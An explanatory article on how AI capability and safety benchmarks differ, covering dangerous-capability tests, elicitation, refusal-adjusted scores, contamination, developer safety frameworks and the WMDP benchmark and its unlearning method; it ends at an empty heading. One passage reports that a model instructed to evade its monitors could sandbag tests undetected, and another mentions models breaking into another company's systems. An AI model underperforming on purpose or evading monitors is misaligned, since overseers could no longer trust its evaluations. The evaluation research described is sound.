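# Capability Benchmarks and Safety Benchmarks for AI: Why the Measurement of Dangerous Capabilities Lags

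## What capability benchmarks, safety benchmarks and dangerous-capability tests measure

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models. Most of the benchmarks that developers quote when they release a model cover useful abilities such as mathematics, programming and science. Others cover harm, including social bias, compliance with harmful requests and knowledge that could contribute to an attack. Developers have many common tests of useful abilities but few of whether a model could help someone cause a catastrophe. In biology and chemistry, part of the reason is that a good test question may contain information that nobody should publish.

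### How a benchmark works

The models tested are mostly large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to answer questions, write code and carry out longer tasks with software tools. To run a benchmark, a tester gives the model each task, records the response and applies the scoring rule. For multiple-choice questions, the score is usually the share the model answers correctly, and random guessing among four options would score about 25%. For open-ended tasks, a person or a second model marks the response against a rubric, a marking scheme that specialists help to write. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises checking a sample of any automated marks against human ones. The network, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, also warns that the wish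 to automate leads testers to favour whatever a machine can easily mark.

A score of 10% may be strong on a very hard test and weak on an easy one, so careful testers give the same tasks to people for comparison. When those people are specialists in the subject, their score is called the expert baseline.

Capability benchmarks test useful ability, and a higher score is better. Safety benchmarks measure harmful behaviour or risk, and they can rank the same models in the opposite order. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-5. GPT-5 is more coherent and knowledgeable, but one might judge it less safe because GPT-2 could not have produced anything useful about weapons. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% reduce safety to a pass-or-fail rate, which gives a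 trivial lapse the same weight as a grave one. They also object to treating such rates as measures of real-world harm. Halving a model's score for toxic language does not necessarily halve the damage that toxic language does.

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could help cause severe harm, whether or not it would agree to do so. It serves the purpose of a safety benchmark but is built like a capability benchmark, which causes much of the confusion about these tests.

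### Can it, will it, and does it help?

People often confuse three questions about a model: what it can do, which requests it refuses, and whether it helps people do more than they could without it.

*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) draws on philosophical work that defines a system as having a capability if it would reliably succeed at the task when it tried. Having a capability (competence) therefore differs from displaying it on a given occasion (performance), and a test records only performance.

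What a model will agree to do depends heavily on its developer. When a model refuses a request, it is normally because the developer trained it to decline requests of that kind. Testers can send harmful requests and count the refusals, or try to get round them. A related question is how a model tends to behave when it acts with little supervision. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the study of such propensities as separate from the study of capabilities, because estimating likely harm requires both.

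Uplift is how much better people do at a task with a model than with the resources they would otherwise have. Questioning the model alone can't measure this, so researchers have to recruit participants and compare how well they do with and without the model.

A driving test can illustrate the difference between the three kinds of measurement. Suppose a model takes a written test of 50 questions with a pass mark of 43, and gets 48 right. It can evidently answer questions about the rules of the road, but the test doesn't show whether it can drive. The developer then trains the model to decline questions about driving. When it retakes the test, it declines 40 questions, answers the other 10 correctly and fails. It still has the knowledge, and anyone who got past the refusals could use it. To find out whether the model helps learners, a researcher would have to give it to half of a group, leave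 the other half with the handbook and the internet, and count how many in each half pass a road test. There might well be no difference, because the handbook already contains the rules and much of driving is tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and seldom write down. In biology and chemistry, the equivalent of the road test is work in a wet lab, a laboratory where people handle biological or chemical materials.

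### A high score as good news and as bad news

A dangerous-capability evaluation is a capability test, so more capable models tend to score higher on it, and higher scores are more worrying. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy for handling risky abilities, describes biological and chemical capabilities as a source of discoveries and cures that can also lower the barriers to weapons. A model that can work out why an experiment failed is useful to a vaccine laboratory and might be useful to an attacker for the same reason.

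One set of results can be used as evidence of both progress and risk. Developers have long quoted scores on GPQA, a set of very hard questions in biology, physics and chemistry, as a sign of scientific progress. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, lists GPQA as a source of expert-level questions for that purpose. The same rise in the biology score could appear as progress in an announcement and as a warning in a risk assessment.

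The same cybersecurity score can be used to advertise a model and to assess its danger. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it advertised the model's score of 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the document reporting the model's tests and safeguards at release, includes the same score among the results behind the company's conclusion that Astra had reached "Critical", the higher of its two levels of dangerous capability. Both uses are fair, because the skill matters to engineers defending a network and to officials worried about attacks on it.

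### What a low score can rule out

Ruling out a danger means showing that a model lacks the capability behind it. A low score shows this only if the testers elicited the model's full ability, and they can fail to do that in several ways.

A test can badly understate a model's capabilities if the model is given poor tools. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) cites a cybersecurity benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model of the time, at first exploited only 5% of the flaws of one type. When a later project gave the same model better supporting software, the figure rose to 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several.

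Refusals also lower scores. Testers can avoid this by using a helpful-only model, a version without trained refusals that the developer uses only for testing, or they can calculate a refusal-adjusted score. If a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and 15 wrongly, and declines 25, its plain score is 60%. OpenAI counts each refusal as a correct answer, a deliberately cautious method that would give 85%. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for biological risk, leaves out the refused questions, which would give 60 out of 75, or 80%. Neither correction measures how the model would have answered, and the cautious one can considerably overstate ability when a model declines often.

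A harder problem is sandbagging, deliberate underperformance on a test. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could underperform without being caught. This makes a low score less reassuring, though it is not evidence that Astra sandbagged in its ordinary tests.

Barnett and Thiergart conclude that tests can establish a lower bound on a model's abilities but not an upper bound, because there is no principled way to tell when elicitation, the work of drawing out a model's best performance, is complete. They allow an exception in principle for misuse by people, since testers need only find more than an attacker could, not everything the model could ever do. Access to a helpful-only model or to further training gives testers an advantage, but it shrinks against a well-funded state and disappears if the model's files leak. A claim to have ruled out a danger therefore applies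 only to a particular kind of attacker, whether or not that attacker is specified. Current tests fall short of even this limited standard, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which notes that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have each reported being unable to rule out harmful biological, cyber or chemical capabilities in their models.

### What a high score can rule in

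Ruling a danger in means showing that the model has the capability. This is difficult in biology and chemistry because the tests rely on proxies, which are safe measurements that stand in for ones that are unsafe or impossible to make. No responsible tester will ask a model to help make a weapon and then see whether the weapon works. Even writing about the subject carries an information hazard, a risk that arises from spreading true information. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) says that methods for drawing more dangerous capabilities out of a model could also be sensitive to share.

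A proxy test made up of harmless questions can rule out a dangerous capability more easily than it can confirm one. Suppose that nobody could carry out a dangerous task without being able to answer certain harmless questions. A model that cannot answer them even when performing at its full ability cannot do the task, but a model that can answer them may still lack other abilities the task requires. Ruling out the capability therefore depends on somebody showing that the questions are truly necessary. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity* makes the general point that validity belongs to the interpretation people attach to a score, and that they have to assemble evidence for that interpretation.

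In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, Carter Musheno similarly argues that a skill becomes a dangerous capability only when it materially weakens some constraint on a credible path to harm, which depends on who is using the model and what they already have. A novice who lacks materials, equipment and practice may gain little from an answer that would save a trained specialist weeks. Musheno notes that in one study non-experts with a model were more likely to write a workable laboratory protocol, while a wet-lab trial found no significant effect on completing the work.

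The gap between proxy and danger is much narrower in cybersecurity, where a test can have the model carry out the feared act itself on an isolated computer. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in the model it was then preparing. By the time it released Astra in September, it had concluded that the model met the Critical threshold. Its finding on biology was weaker. It treated Astra as having reached the lower "High" level as a precaution, and said that further wet-lab studies might change that conclusion.

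### How tests wear out

A test is saturated when scores are so high that it no longer distinguishes between models or informs a decision. A saturated capability benchmark can be replaced with a harder one. Saturation is a bigger problem for a dangerous-capability test, which may show that every recent model is above the level of concern, but not how far above or whether the newest model is more dangerous than the last. OpenAI retired two of its older cybersecurity tests for this reason when it assessed Astra.

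Contamination, when a model's training data includes test questions or answers, also makes a score untrustworthy. OpenAI suspected it in Astra's perfect result on ExploitBench. On one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then succeeded by using a different known flaw that it recalled. The company therefore built a new version of the test from flaws made public after the period covered by Astra's training data, and Astra still did far better than its predecessor. Keeping questions private also reduces contamination and, in biology, limits the release of hazardous information, but it prevents outsiders from checking the questions or repeating the test.

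### From test results to safeguards

Test results matter in practice largely because developers have safety frameworks describing how they will respond to them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies that have published such frameworks. The frameworks are built around capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model would pose severe risk and require new protections. Google DeepMind, for instance, identifies the main foreseeable routes to severe harm in version 3.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* and sets each threshold at the minimum capability a model would need to cause that harm.

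In biology and chemistry, a model reaches OpenAI's High threshold if it could meaningfully help a novice, someone with a basic technical background, create a known threat. It reaches Critical if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could make one itself through connected equipment without human intervention. No test measures either level directly, so the company gives each automated test an indicative threshold, a score chosen in advance as a sign that a model may have reached the level of concern. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and can recommend that the company treat the threshold as crossed or not crossed, or commission slower and more expensive evidence such as wet-lab studies. Leadership makes the final decision. A model at High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at Critical also needs them during development.

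The wording of such rules determines what a developer must do when a test is inconclusive. Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could release a model if its abilities were sufficiently far from the next threshold, or if the stronger safeguards were already in place. A developer that "cannot rule out" that a model is near the threshold therefore needs the safeguards, even when nobody has demonstrated a danger. The policies are still changing. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaced the earlier rules in February and includes Risk Reports and external review of them. In August, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks after the first signs that Astra might be Critical and a separate incident in which its models had broken into another company's systems. It announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical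 capabilities* (2026) that it would revise its framework too.

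## How large the gap is: three counts

Nobody keeps a complete register of AI benchmarks, so no single figure can show how far safety testing trails capability testing. Researchers have instead made three partial counts, which cover the scores developers publish, the topics of questions in well-known benchmarks, and how safety benchmarks work. All three use a broad definition of safety that includes social bias and factual errors, and only a small part of each concerns dangerous capabilities.

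### Which tests developers report

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, compares what developers reported about seven well-known models from 2025. One table covers nine capability benchmarks. They include GPQA, the set of hard science questions; MMLU, a large collection of exam questions; and SWE-bench Verified, which asks a model to fix faults in real software. A matching table covers nine benchmarks of "responsible AI", among them BBQ, a test of social bias; SimpleQA, a test of factual accuracy; and HarmBench and StrongREJECT, which measure how a model responds to harmful requests. A tick in either table means that the developer published a score for that model. Adding up the ticks gives these totals:

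| Model | Capability benchmarks reported (of 9) | Responsible-AI benchmarks reported (of 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 | 3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 8 | 1 |
| Gemini 3 | 8 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 6 | 0 |
| Mistral 3 Large | 3 | 1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 3 | 0 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0 | 0 |

Developers reported results for 36 of the 63 cells in the capability table and 5 of the 63 in the responsible-AI table. Only Anthropic, with Claude Opus 4.5, reported more than two of the responsible-AI benchmarks.

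Some companies publish little about anything, which might explain part of the difference, but the contrast is sharper when their three models are left out. xAI reported no benchmark from either list for Grok 4.1, while Meta (for Llama 4 Maverick) and Mistral reported three capability benchmarks each. For the other four models, developers filled 30 of 36 capability cells and 4 of 36 responsible-AI cells.

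An empty cell means that the developer published no score on a shared benchmark, though it may have tested extensively for the risk in private. Stanford HAI notes that the leading companies run internal evaluations and red-teaming, in which people try to provoke harmful behaviour, but rarely disclose the results through a common set of benchmarks. OpenAI, for instance, judges its models' biology results against indicative thresholds that it sets itself. If one company reports 60% on its own biology test and another reports 80% on a different one, nobody can tell from those scores which model knows more.

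The choice of benchmarks also affects the totals. Stanford HAI describes the main capability benchmarks in its table as the shared standard for reporting, so we would expect many developers to report them. Most of the responsible-AI benchmarks date from 2024 and BBQ from 2021. A developer might skip an old test because it is saturated, and the tables don't show whether a test was left out for that reason or to avoid it. Even so, Stanford HAI found a similar gap in its 2024 and 2025 editions, so the age of a few tests is unlikely to explain all of it. Disclosure in general has also worsened. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which grades developers on how much they reveal, fell from 58 to 40 in 2025.

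Outside testers fill some of the gap. The best-known public comparison sites, such as Artificial Analysis and Epoch's Benchmarking Hub, mostly rank models on reasoning, coding and mathematics, but others run shared safety tests. On one of these, AILuminate, several leading models were rated "Good" or "Very Good" in ordinary use, and every model tested did worse when the prompts were designed to defeat its safeguards. Customers can therefore compare how readily some models comply with harmful requests, even where the developers have published nothing. These tests do not measure what a model could do if its refusals failed.

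Only two of the nine responsible-AI benchmarks in the tables test abilities that could contribute directly to severe harm: Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, and WMDP, a public test of weapons-related knowledge. Most of the 14 cells for these two benchmarks are also empty, but that is a small sample for drawing conclusions about how developers test for weapons risks.

### What the questions in common benchmarks cover

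A developer could report results on every popular benchmark and still provide little evidence about severe risks if the questions didn't test for them. In 2025, researchers investigated this by sorting 194,955 questions from six well-known benchmarks. They took their categories from the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which lists 13 capabilities and nine tendencies that could contribute to large-scale harm.

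The researchers picked benchmarks that major developers often cite when they release a model. MMLU supplied 59% of the questions and BBQ another 30%. The rest came from BBH and CommonsenseQA, which test reasoning and everyday knowledge; TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions; and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions.

There were too many questions to label by hand, so the researchers used a language model. Specialists first labelled 597 questions. The researchers compared three models against those labels and used the best, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, to label the full collection. Agreement between that model and the specialists was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for tendencies, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

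The model assigned no questions to three capabilities that matter for loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system: evading human oversight, self-replication or self-improvement, and carrying out AI research. It assigned 5 questions to autonomy, 31 to offensive hacking, and 17 to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but more than 100,000 to the tendency to hallucinate, or state falsehoods as facts.

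Some of these numbers are much more reliable than others. The hallucination total is large mainly because the researchers counted a wrong answer to a factual exam question as a hallucination, so most of MMLU was classed as a hallucination test. That total also differs by about 2% between their tables, although every capability count matches. The model classed 1,852 of the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam as tests of a tendency to "deploy harmfully", which is a strange label for questions in an academic exam.

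That label inflates the coverage of weapons risks. The researchers reported that 3,396 questions, or 1.7% of the total, concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, a figure they reached by combining several categories. Nearly all of these questions came from harmful deployment and a general category called lawlessness. Only the 17 questions mentioned above, about 0.5% of the 3,396, concerned the weapons-related capability itself.

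The check against human labels is weak evidence that the model labelled such small categories correctly. If weapons questions are as rare as 17 in 194,955, the sample of 597 probably contained none, and the specialists would have had no chance to see whether the model recognised them. The model might have missed some, but it would have to have missed thousands to change the overall result.

A more serious limit is the choice of benchmarks. Exam questions and questions about social stereotypes were never likely to test whether a model can copy itself to another computer. The researchers included no purpose-built dangerous-capability evaluation, such as WMDP, and none of the confidential tests that developers run or commission. Their zeros therefore show that people can learn almost nothing about loss of control from the scores most often quoted at a model's release, but not that nobody has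 built a test for it.

### How safety benchmarks are built

Yu and colleagues examined AI safety benchmarks. They searched papers from leading conferences and a large preprint library for the word "benchmark" alongside terms such as "safety", "fairness", "privacy" or "adversarial". After discarding irrelevant papers, they recorded the features of the remaining benchmarks in batches. They stopped finding new patterns after about 160 benchmarks, but continued to 210 to make sure.

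The figure of 210 is therefore a sample size, and the total number of safety benchmarks is larger. Yu and colleagues describe their exact counts as "indicative trends", since the coding depended on human judgement. Their search was also better suited to finding tests of bias or harmful compliance than tests of weapons-related ability. It did not include terms such as "misuse", "biosecurity" or "dangerous capability", so a paper on those subjects would appear only if it also used one of the search terms. The sample does include WMDP and Cybench, along with many tests of stereotypes, toxic language and resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get round a model's refusals.

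The team sorted the benchmarks by how well researchers already understood the risk. In its count, 170 test only known risks, using prepared material such as a fixed set of prompts about stereotypes. Another 33 look for new forms of an expected problem, for instance by generating variations on harmful requests. Five deal with problems that are well documented elsewhere in machine learning but rarely treated as safety issues, such as systems failing on data unlike their training data. Two uncovered risks that nobody had anticipated. In one of them, researchers had language models write the test questions, which exposed behaviour the researchers were not looking for.

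This imbalance is partly unavoidable, because a fixed test with a scoring rule needs a target, and it is not always a fault. Governments already fear that AI could help with biological weapons, and even a very good test of that risk belongs among the 170, where Yu and colleagues place WMDP. The imbalance is a more serious problem when a developer uses good results on known risks to suggest that a model is safe in general. Only 72 of the 210 benchmarks come with a clear statement of the risks they leave out.

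How the benchmarks treat severity matters more for catastrophic risks. Of the 210 benchmarks, 166 use pass-or-fail rates as their main or only measure. Only 36 distinguish between levels of harm, and 14 of those justify the levels by citing earlier research, an industry standard or a policy. The other 22 rely on the designers' judgement or a language model's ratings, or give no reason.

A worked example shows how misleading a plain failure rate can be. Claude 3 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, refused 80.6% of the prompts about sexual content in a benchmark called AIR-Bench 2024 and 84.8% of those about violence and extremism. The two results look similar. In a large collection of real chatbot conversations, however, sexual content accounted for 5.93% of queries and violence and extremism for 0.79%. Yu and colleagues multiplied each share by the proportion of prompts that the model had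 not refused:

- sexual content: 19.4% × 5.93% ≈ 1.15% of all queries
- violence and extremism: 15.2% × 0.79% ≈ 0.12% of all queries

By this estimate, users would encounter one kind of failure almost ten times as often as the other. The exact ratio means little, because the calculation assumes that benchmark prompts resemble real requests, and the conversations came from a particular group of users. The calculation also ignores severity. The same method would make the risk from weapons look negligible because very few people ask for help with them, although one success could do more damage than millions of everyday failures.

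Yu and colleagues therefore want benchmark designers to combine likelihood with severity, as engineers do when they assess a power station. In their copyright example, they took a model that failed on 0.6% of copyright-related test prompts and multiplied that rate by the share of relevant queries, the chance of legal action, the number of queries a year and the typical court award. This gave an expected cost of around $10,000 a year for a medium-sized platform. Copyright estimates can draw on a long record of court damages, but no equivalent record exists for biological attacks carried out with the help of AI, so any severity scale for them has to rest largely on expert judgement.

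Two other common features make the tests a poor match for realistic misuse. Of the 210 benchmarks, 186 use fixed data, which leaves them open to contamination, and 143 judge the model on a single exchange. Someone attempting difficult laboratory work would be more likely to return repeatedly, describe what went wrong and ask what to try next. A model's answer to one question is weak evidence of how useful it would be over several weeks of such exchanges.

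Yu and colleagues also turned their recommendations into a checklist and used it to assess AIR-Bench 2024. The benchmark takes its risk categories from eight government regulations and 16 company policies, so its designers had thought carefully about whose definition of harm to use. It fully met 7 of the 37 items, partly met 15 and did not meet the other 15. This result depends on the team's own choice of items, and some are expensive to meet, such as continual feedback from affected communities. Others are routine in most sciences, such as reporting confidence intervals. AIR-Bench 2024 gives none for its refusal rates, so a reader can't tell whether a small difference between two models is real.

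### When safety scores follow general ability

A safety score can improve without any work on safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) measured how often this happens by comparing safety scores with general ability. The title refers to presenting an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety.

They took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks and rescaled each benchmark to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores along which the models differ most. That combination accounted for 70.8% of the variation between models. If *B* is the table of rescaled scores and *PC₁* is the list of weights, the general capabilities score of model *i* is (*B* · *PC₁*)ᵢ.

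Finally, Ren and colleagues ranked the models by this capabilities score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely each safety ranking matched the capabilities ranking. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, and −100% means they are exactly reversed. They treated anything below 40% as low. The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so a safety benchmark at that level tracks general ability about as closely as an ordinary capability test does.

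| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with general ability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Answering expert-level science questions | 77.7% |
| BBQ, unambiguous questions | Choosing an answer that the text supports | 76.8% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
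| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Not filling gaps with stereotypes | −37.3% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful conduct in text-based games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

A higher score always means safer, so the more capable models tended to do worse on the last three tests. Scores on many safety benchmarks, though far from all, therefore rose with general ability.

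The difference is easy to miss in BBQ, which has two kinds of questions. The ambiguous questions do not contain enough information to settle the answer, so a model that picks an answer anyway may be relying on a stereotype. The unambiguous questions do contain the answer, and a model can get them right largely by reading carefully. BBQ includes them as a comparison, but Ren and colleagues found Google DeepMind presenting results of that kind as a measure of safety.

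Even the choice of formula can change what a test measures. Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. A well-calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. When Ren and colleagues measured calibration with the Brier score, a standard formula whose result also improves when a model gets more answers right, the scores had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy. With a formula that isolates the mismatch between confidence and accuracy, the correlation fell to 20.1%. A developer who compared two models using the Brier score could easily report better calibration when the newer model was only more accurate.

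These results are for 2024 models, and some of the correlations may have changed since. Ren and colleagues also point out that a low correlation does not show whether a benchmark is good, because a test that produced random scores would have one too.

Their criticism applies differently to dangerous-capability evaluations, where scores are supposed to rise with ability. For these, the useful question is whether the test reveals anything that a general science exam would not. GPQA is used to measure both progress and risk, but Ren and colleagues' study includes it because safety researchers use it in experiments on how people might supervise models that know more than they do.

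### Which gaps the evidence supports

None of this shows that there are too few safety benchmarks. Yu and colleagues found 210 without trying to find them all, and nobody has counted capability benchmarks by the same method, so we have no comparable number. Dangerous-capability evaluations are scarce in their sample, but they did not design their search to find such evaluations, and it could not have found tests that companies keep private.

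The evidence is strongest for a gap in reporting, because Stanford HAI compared both kinds of benchmark for the same models. The difference is too large to be explained by the choice of a few rows, and it persists among the companies that publish the most. Outsiders can narrow the reporting gap by running public safety tests themselves. They can do much less of this for dangerous capabilities, where the best evidence may come from a helpful-only model that only the developer can provide.

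The coverage finding is narrower because it applies only to the most frequently quoted general benchmarks, which contain almost nothing on weapons or loss of control. Counting exam questions can't show whether specialised tests cover those risks well.

The quality problems are real, but they do not show that safety benchmarks are worse made than capability benchmarks. MMLU and GPQA also consist of fixed questions, posed one at a time, with right and wrong answers. This design is a bigger problem in a safety test because people use the results differently. A mathematics benchmark can reasonably give every problem equal weight, since a wrong answer in the test harms nobody and the score is mainly used to rank models. A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know how bad its failures could be, which a ranking does not show.

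## WMDP: a public test of weapons-related knowledge

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP) is public, unlike most biological and chemical tests of AI models, so anyone can download its questions and run them on any model. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) argued that private tests cover only a few specific routes to harm, so a low score on one leaves the other routes unexamined. They also wanted to give researchers outside the AI companies a way to measure safeguards.

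### Writing questions near the hazard

The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, created WMDP with the data company Scale AI and a group of academics and technical consultants, who wrote the questions. The final set has 3,668 multiple-choice questions with four options each: 1,273 on biology, 408 on chemistry and 1,987 on cybersecurity. It cost more than $200,000, or about $55 a question. The first release had 4,157 questions, which is the total given in the Center for AI Safety's announcement, *The WMDP Benchmark*.

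Li and colleagues began with threat models, which describe how an attacker might proceed from one stage to the next and where a language model might help. They then wrote questions about what the attacker would need to know, but left out the dangerous knowledge itself. They divide knowledge into ordinary science that a model should keep, hazardous information that nobody should publish, and specialised knowledge in between. WMDP's questions come from this middle category, and each concerns a precursor to the hazardous knowledge, something closely related to it, or a component of it.

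As a harmless comparison, suppose an examiner wants to know whether someone could forge a banknote, but doesn't want to set an exam in forgery. The examiner might ask about engraving, which a forger would learn first (a precursor), how printers make share certificates (a neighbour), or how a particular ink behaves (a component). Someone who knew none of this would be unlikely to forge a note, but many honest printers would do well on the exam.

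The biology questions cover six topics, including the documented history of biological weapons, published research on making pathogens more dangerous, and the engineered viruses used in gene therapy. Li and colleagues left out some areas of dual-use biology and limited what they included about the final stage of an attack. They also avoided protective knowledge such as laboratory safety, because they wanted other researchers to use the benchmark to remove dangerous knowledge from models without removing knowledge of how to work safely.

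At least two experts from different organisations checked every question for quality. In a separate sensitivity review, specialists flagged any question that worried them, and the team dropped it at once. Most concerns were about biology and chemistry, so two further experts judged each question in those subjects. Finally, the team had the whole set assessed against American export-control rules, with advice from outside lawyers.

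The review removed 122 biology questions, about one for every ten published. Li and colleagues kept the removed questions private and later used them to check whether the published ones were a good proxy for more hazardous knowledge.

### Checking whether a model has lost the knowledge

WMDP's second purpose is to test unlearning, the attempt to remove particular knowledge from a model after training. Perfect unlearning would leave none of that knowledge to extract, whereas a model trained to refuse still retains it. A successful method should lower the WMDP score to 25%, the result of random guessing, without reducing scores on general tests.

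Li and colleagues built such a method, called RMU. It continues a model's training with two goals, which they combine in a single quantity for the training to minimise:

*L* = *L*(forget) + α · *L*(retain)

The first term falls as the model's internal signals on hazardous text move towards a fixed random pattern, which later parts of the model cannot easily interpret. The second falls as its signals on Wikipedia text stay close to those of the original model. The number α sets the balance between them. These were the results for three openly available models:

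| Model | WMDP biology, before and after | MMLU, all subjects | MMLU, virology only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7% → 31.2% | 58.1% → 57.1% | 52.4% → 25.9% |
| Yi-34B | 75.3% → 30.7% | 72.6% → 70.6% | 57.2% → 22.3% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8% → 34.0% | 68.2% → 67.1% | 50.0% → 34.3% |

The biology scores fell close to chance, and general knowledge scores barely dropped. But the last column shows that two of the three models did no better than guessing on MMLU's virology questions, which cover ordinary academic material. RMU had removed, or at least blocked, a good deal of harmless knowledge along with the hazardous knowledge it targeted.

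Li and colleagues gave the 122 private questions to Zephyr-7B before and after unlearning, and each time it scored about as well on them as on the public set. This is useful evidence that scores on the public questions track scores on more sensitive ones, but it comes from one small model. With only 122 questions, a score near 60% has a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way. Li and colleagues go too far in saying the result shows that models with lower WMDP scores are less capable of malicious use, because they compared scores on two multiple-choice tests and never measured what anyone could do with the model.

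Researchers still use WMDP for this purpose. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (November 2026) compares a new unlearning method with RMU on Zephyr-7B, which the original study also used, and on the smaller Phi-1.5B. Models this small take little compute to experiment on, but success with them is weak evidence that a method would work on a leading model.

### Guessing without the question

Multiple-choice tests often give away some of their answers. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) found that the longest option was correct in 42% of WMDP's biology questions. Options such as "All of the above" were also correct most of the time. A small Google model answered 172 questions correctly whatever order the options came in, and it still got 39 of those right every time when the question was deleted.

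In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) measured the problem more fully by showing three larger models only the four answer options for each biology question. The models scored 54.67%, 51.38% and 50.12%, about twice the 25% expected from random guessing. All three chose the right answer on 405 of the 1,273 questions (31.81%). If their successes had been unrelated, we would expect about 180 such questions, so the models were evidently using many of the same clues.

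The answers have been online since March 2024, so contamination of the training data might have explained these scores. O'Brien and colleagues therefore included Llama 3.3, whose training data reportedly ends in December 2023, and it scored the highest of the three models.

Some of this guessing probably draws on biology. If three options are plainly false statements, a well-informed model can reject them without seeing the question. But 25% is still too low a baseline for judging a WMDP score. A model that got all 405 guessable questions right and chose at random on the other 868 would score about 49%.

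Guessable questions can also exaggerate the differences between models. O'Brien and colleagues trained one model on ordinary data and others on data with text about dual-use biology filtered out. On the full biology set, the ordinary model scored 52.79% and the most strictly filtered one 39.91%, a gap of nearly 13 percentage points. On the 868 questions left after they removed the guessable ones, the scores were 43.20% and 34.68%, a gap of under nine points.

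### Biology scores in 2026

By 2026, companies were reporting WMDP scores alongside results from several harder tests. Amazon used WMDP to assess Nova 2.0 Lite, a general-purpose model. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026) gives the model's biology score as about 82% and describes its WMDP results as typical of frontier models. The paper treats WMDP as a measure of how much hazardous knowledge a model can recall, and also bases its conclusion on other evidence, including experts' attempts to provoke harmful answers and a large study with human participants.

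Meta used WMDP in deciding whether to publish the files of a coding model called Code World Model. In Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), the model scores 78.1% on biology, below three other models that anyone could already download. Meta concluded from this and its other tests that publication would add no frontier risk beyond what already existed. It warns that its tests do not cover every ability that could matter in real use, and that it did not try retraining the model for harmful purposes, which someone with the files could do.

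| Model | Source of the score | WMDP biology |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Li and colleagues, 2024 | 82.2% |
| Nova 1.0 Pro | Krishna and colleagues, 2026 | about 82% |
| Nova 2.0 Lite | Krishna and colleagues, 2026 | about 82% |
| Nova Premier | Krishna and colleagues, 2026 | about 84% |
| Code World Model | Meta, 2026 | 78.1% |
| Qwen3-Coder | Meta, 2026 | 83.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Meta, 2026 | 86.3% |
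| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta, 2026 | 86.4% |

These testers did not all use the same settings, so small differences between their results mean little. But the test was close to saturation for leading models from the start. GPT-4 had reached 82.2% by the time WMDP came out, and models that companies assessed two years later scored within about four points of that.

Other tests show differences between models that the WMDP biology score misses. Nova 2.0 Lite had the same WMDP score as the older Nova 1.0 Pro, but it found the mistake in a laboratory protocol 24% of the time, against 11% for its predecessor. In Meta's results, gpt-oss-120b and Llama 4 Maverick are a tenth of a point apart on WMDP, but they scored 40.7% and 27.3% respectively on the text questions of the Virology Capabilities Test, a harder test of laboratory troubleshooting. The size of that gap is uncertain because the test had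 only 101 text questions, but the WMDP scores would not have suggested a gap at all.

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) replaces the biology part of WMDP with harder tests from SecureBio and keeps only the chemistry part. It cautions that a higher score on such a forced-choice test does not by itself demonstrate an ability to use chemical weapons. It adds that the score measures knowledge, not whether the model would help someone in conversation. Reflection AI compared the probabilities the model gave to the letters A, B, C and D and took the highest as its answer. The model wrote nothing, so it had no opportunity to refuse explicitly.

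### The case for and against a public test

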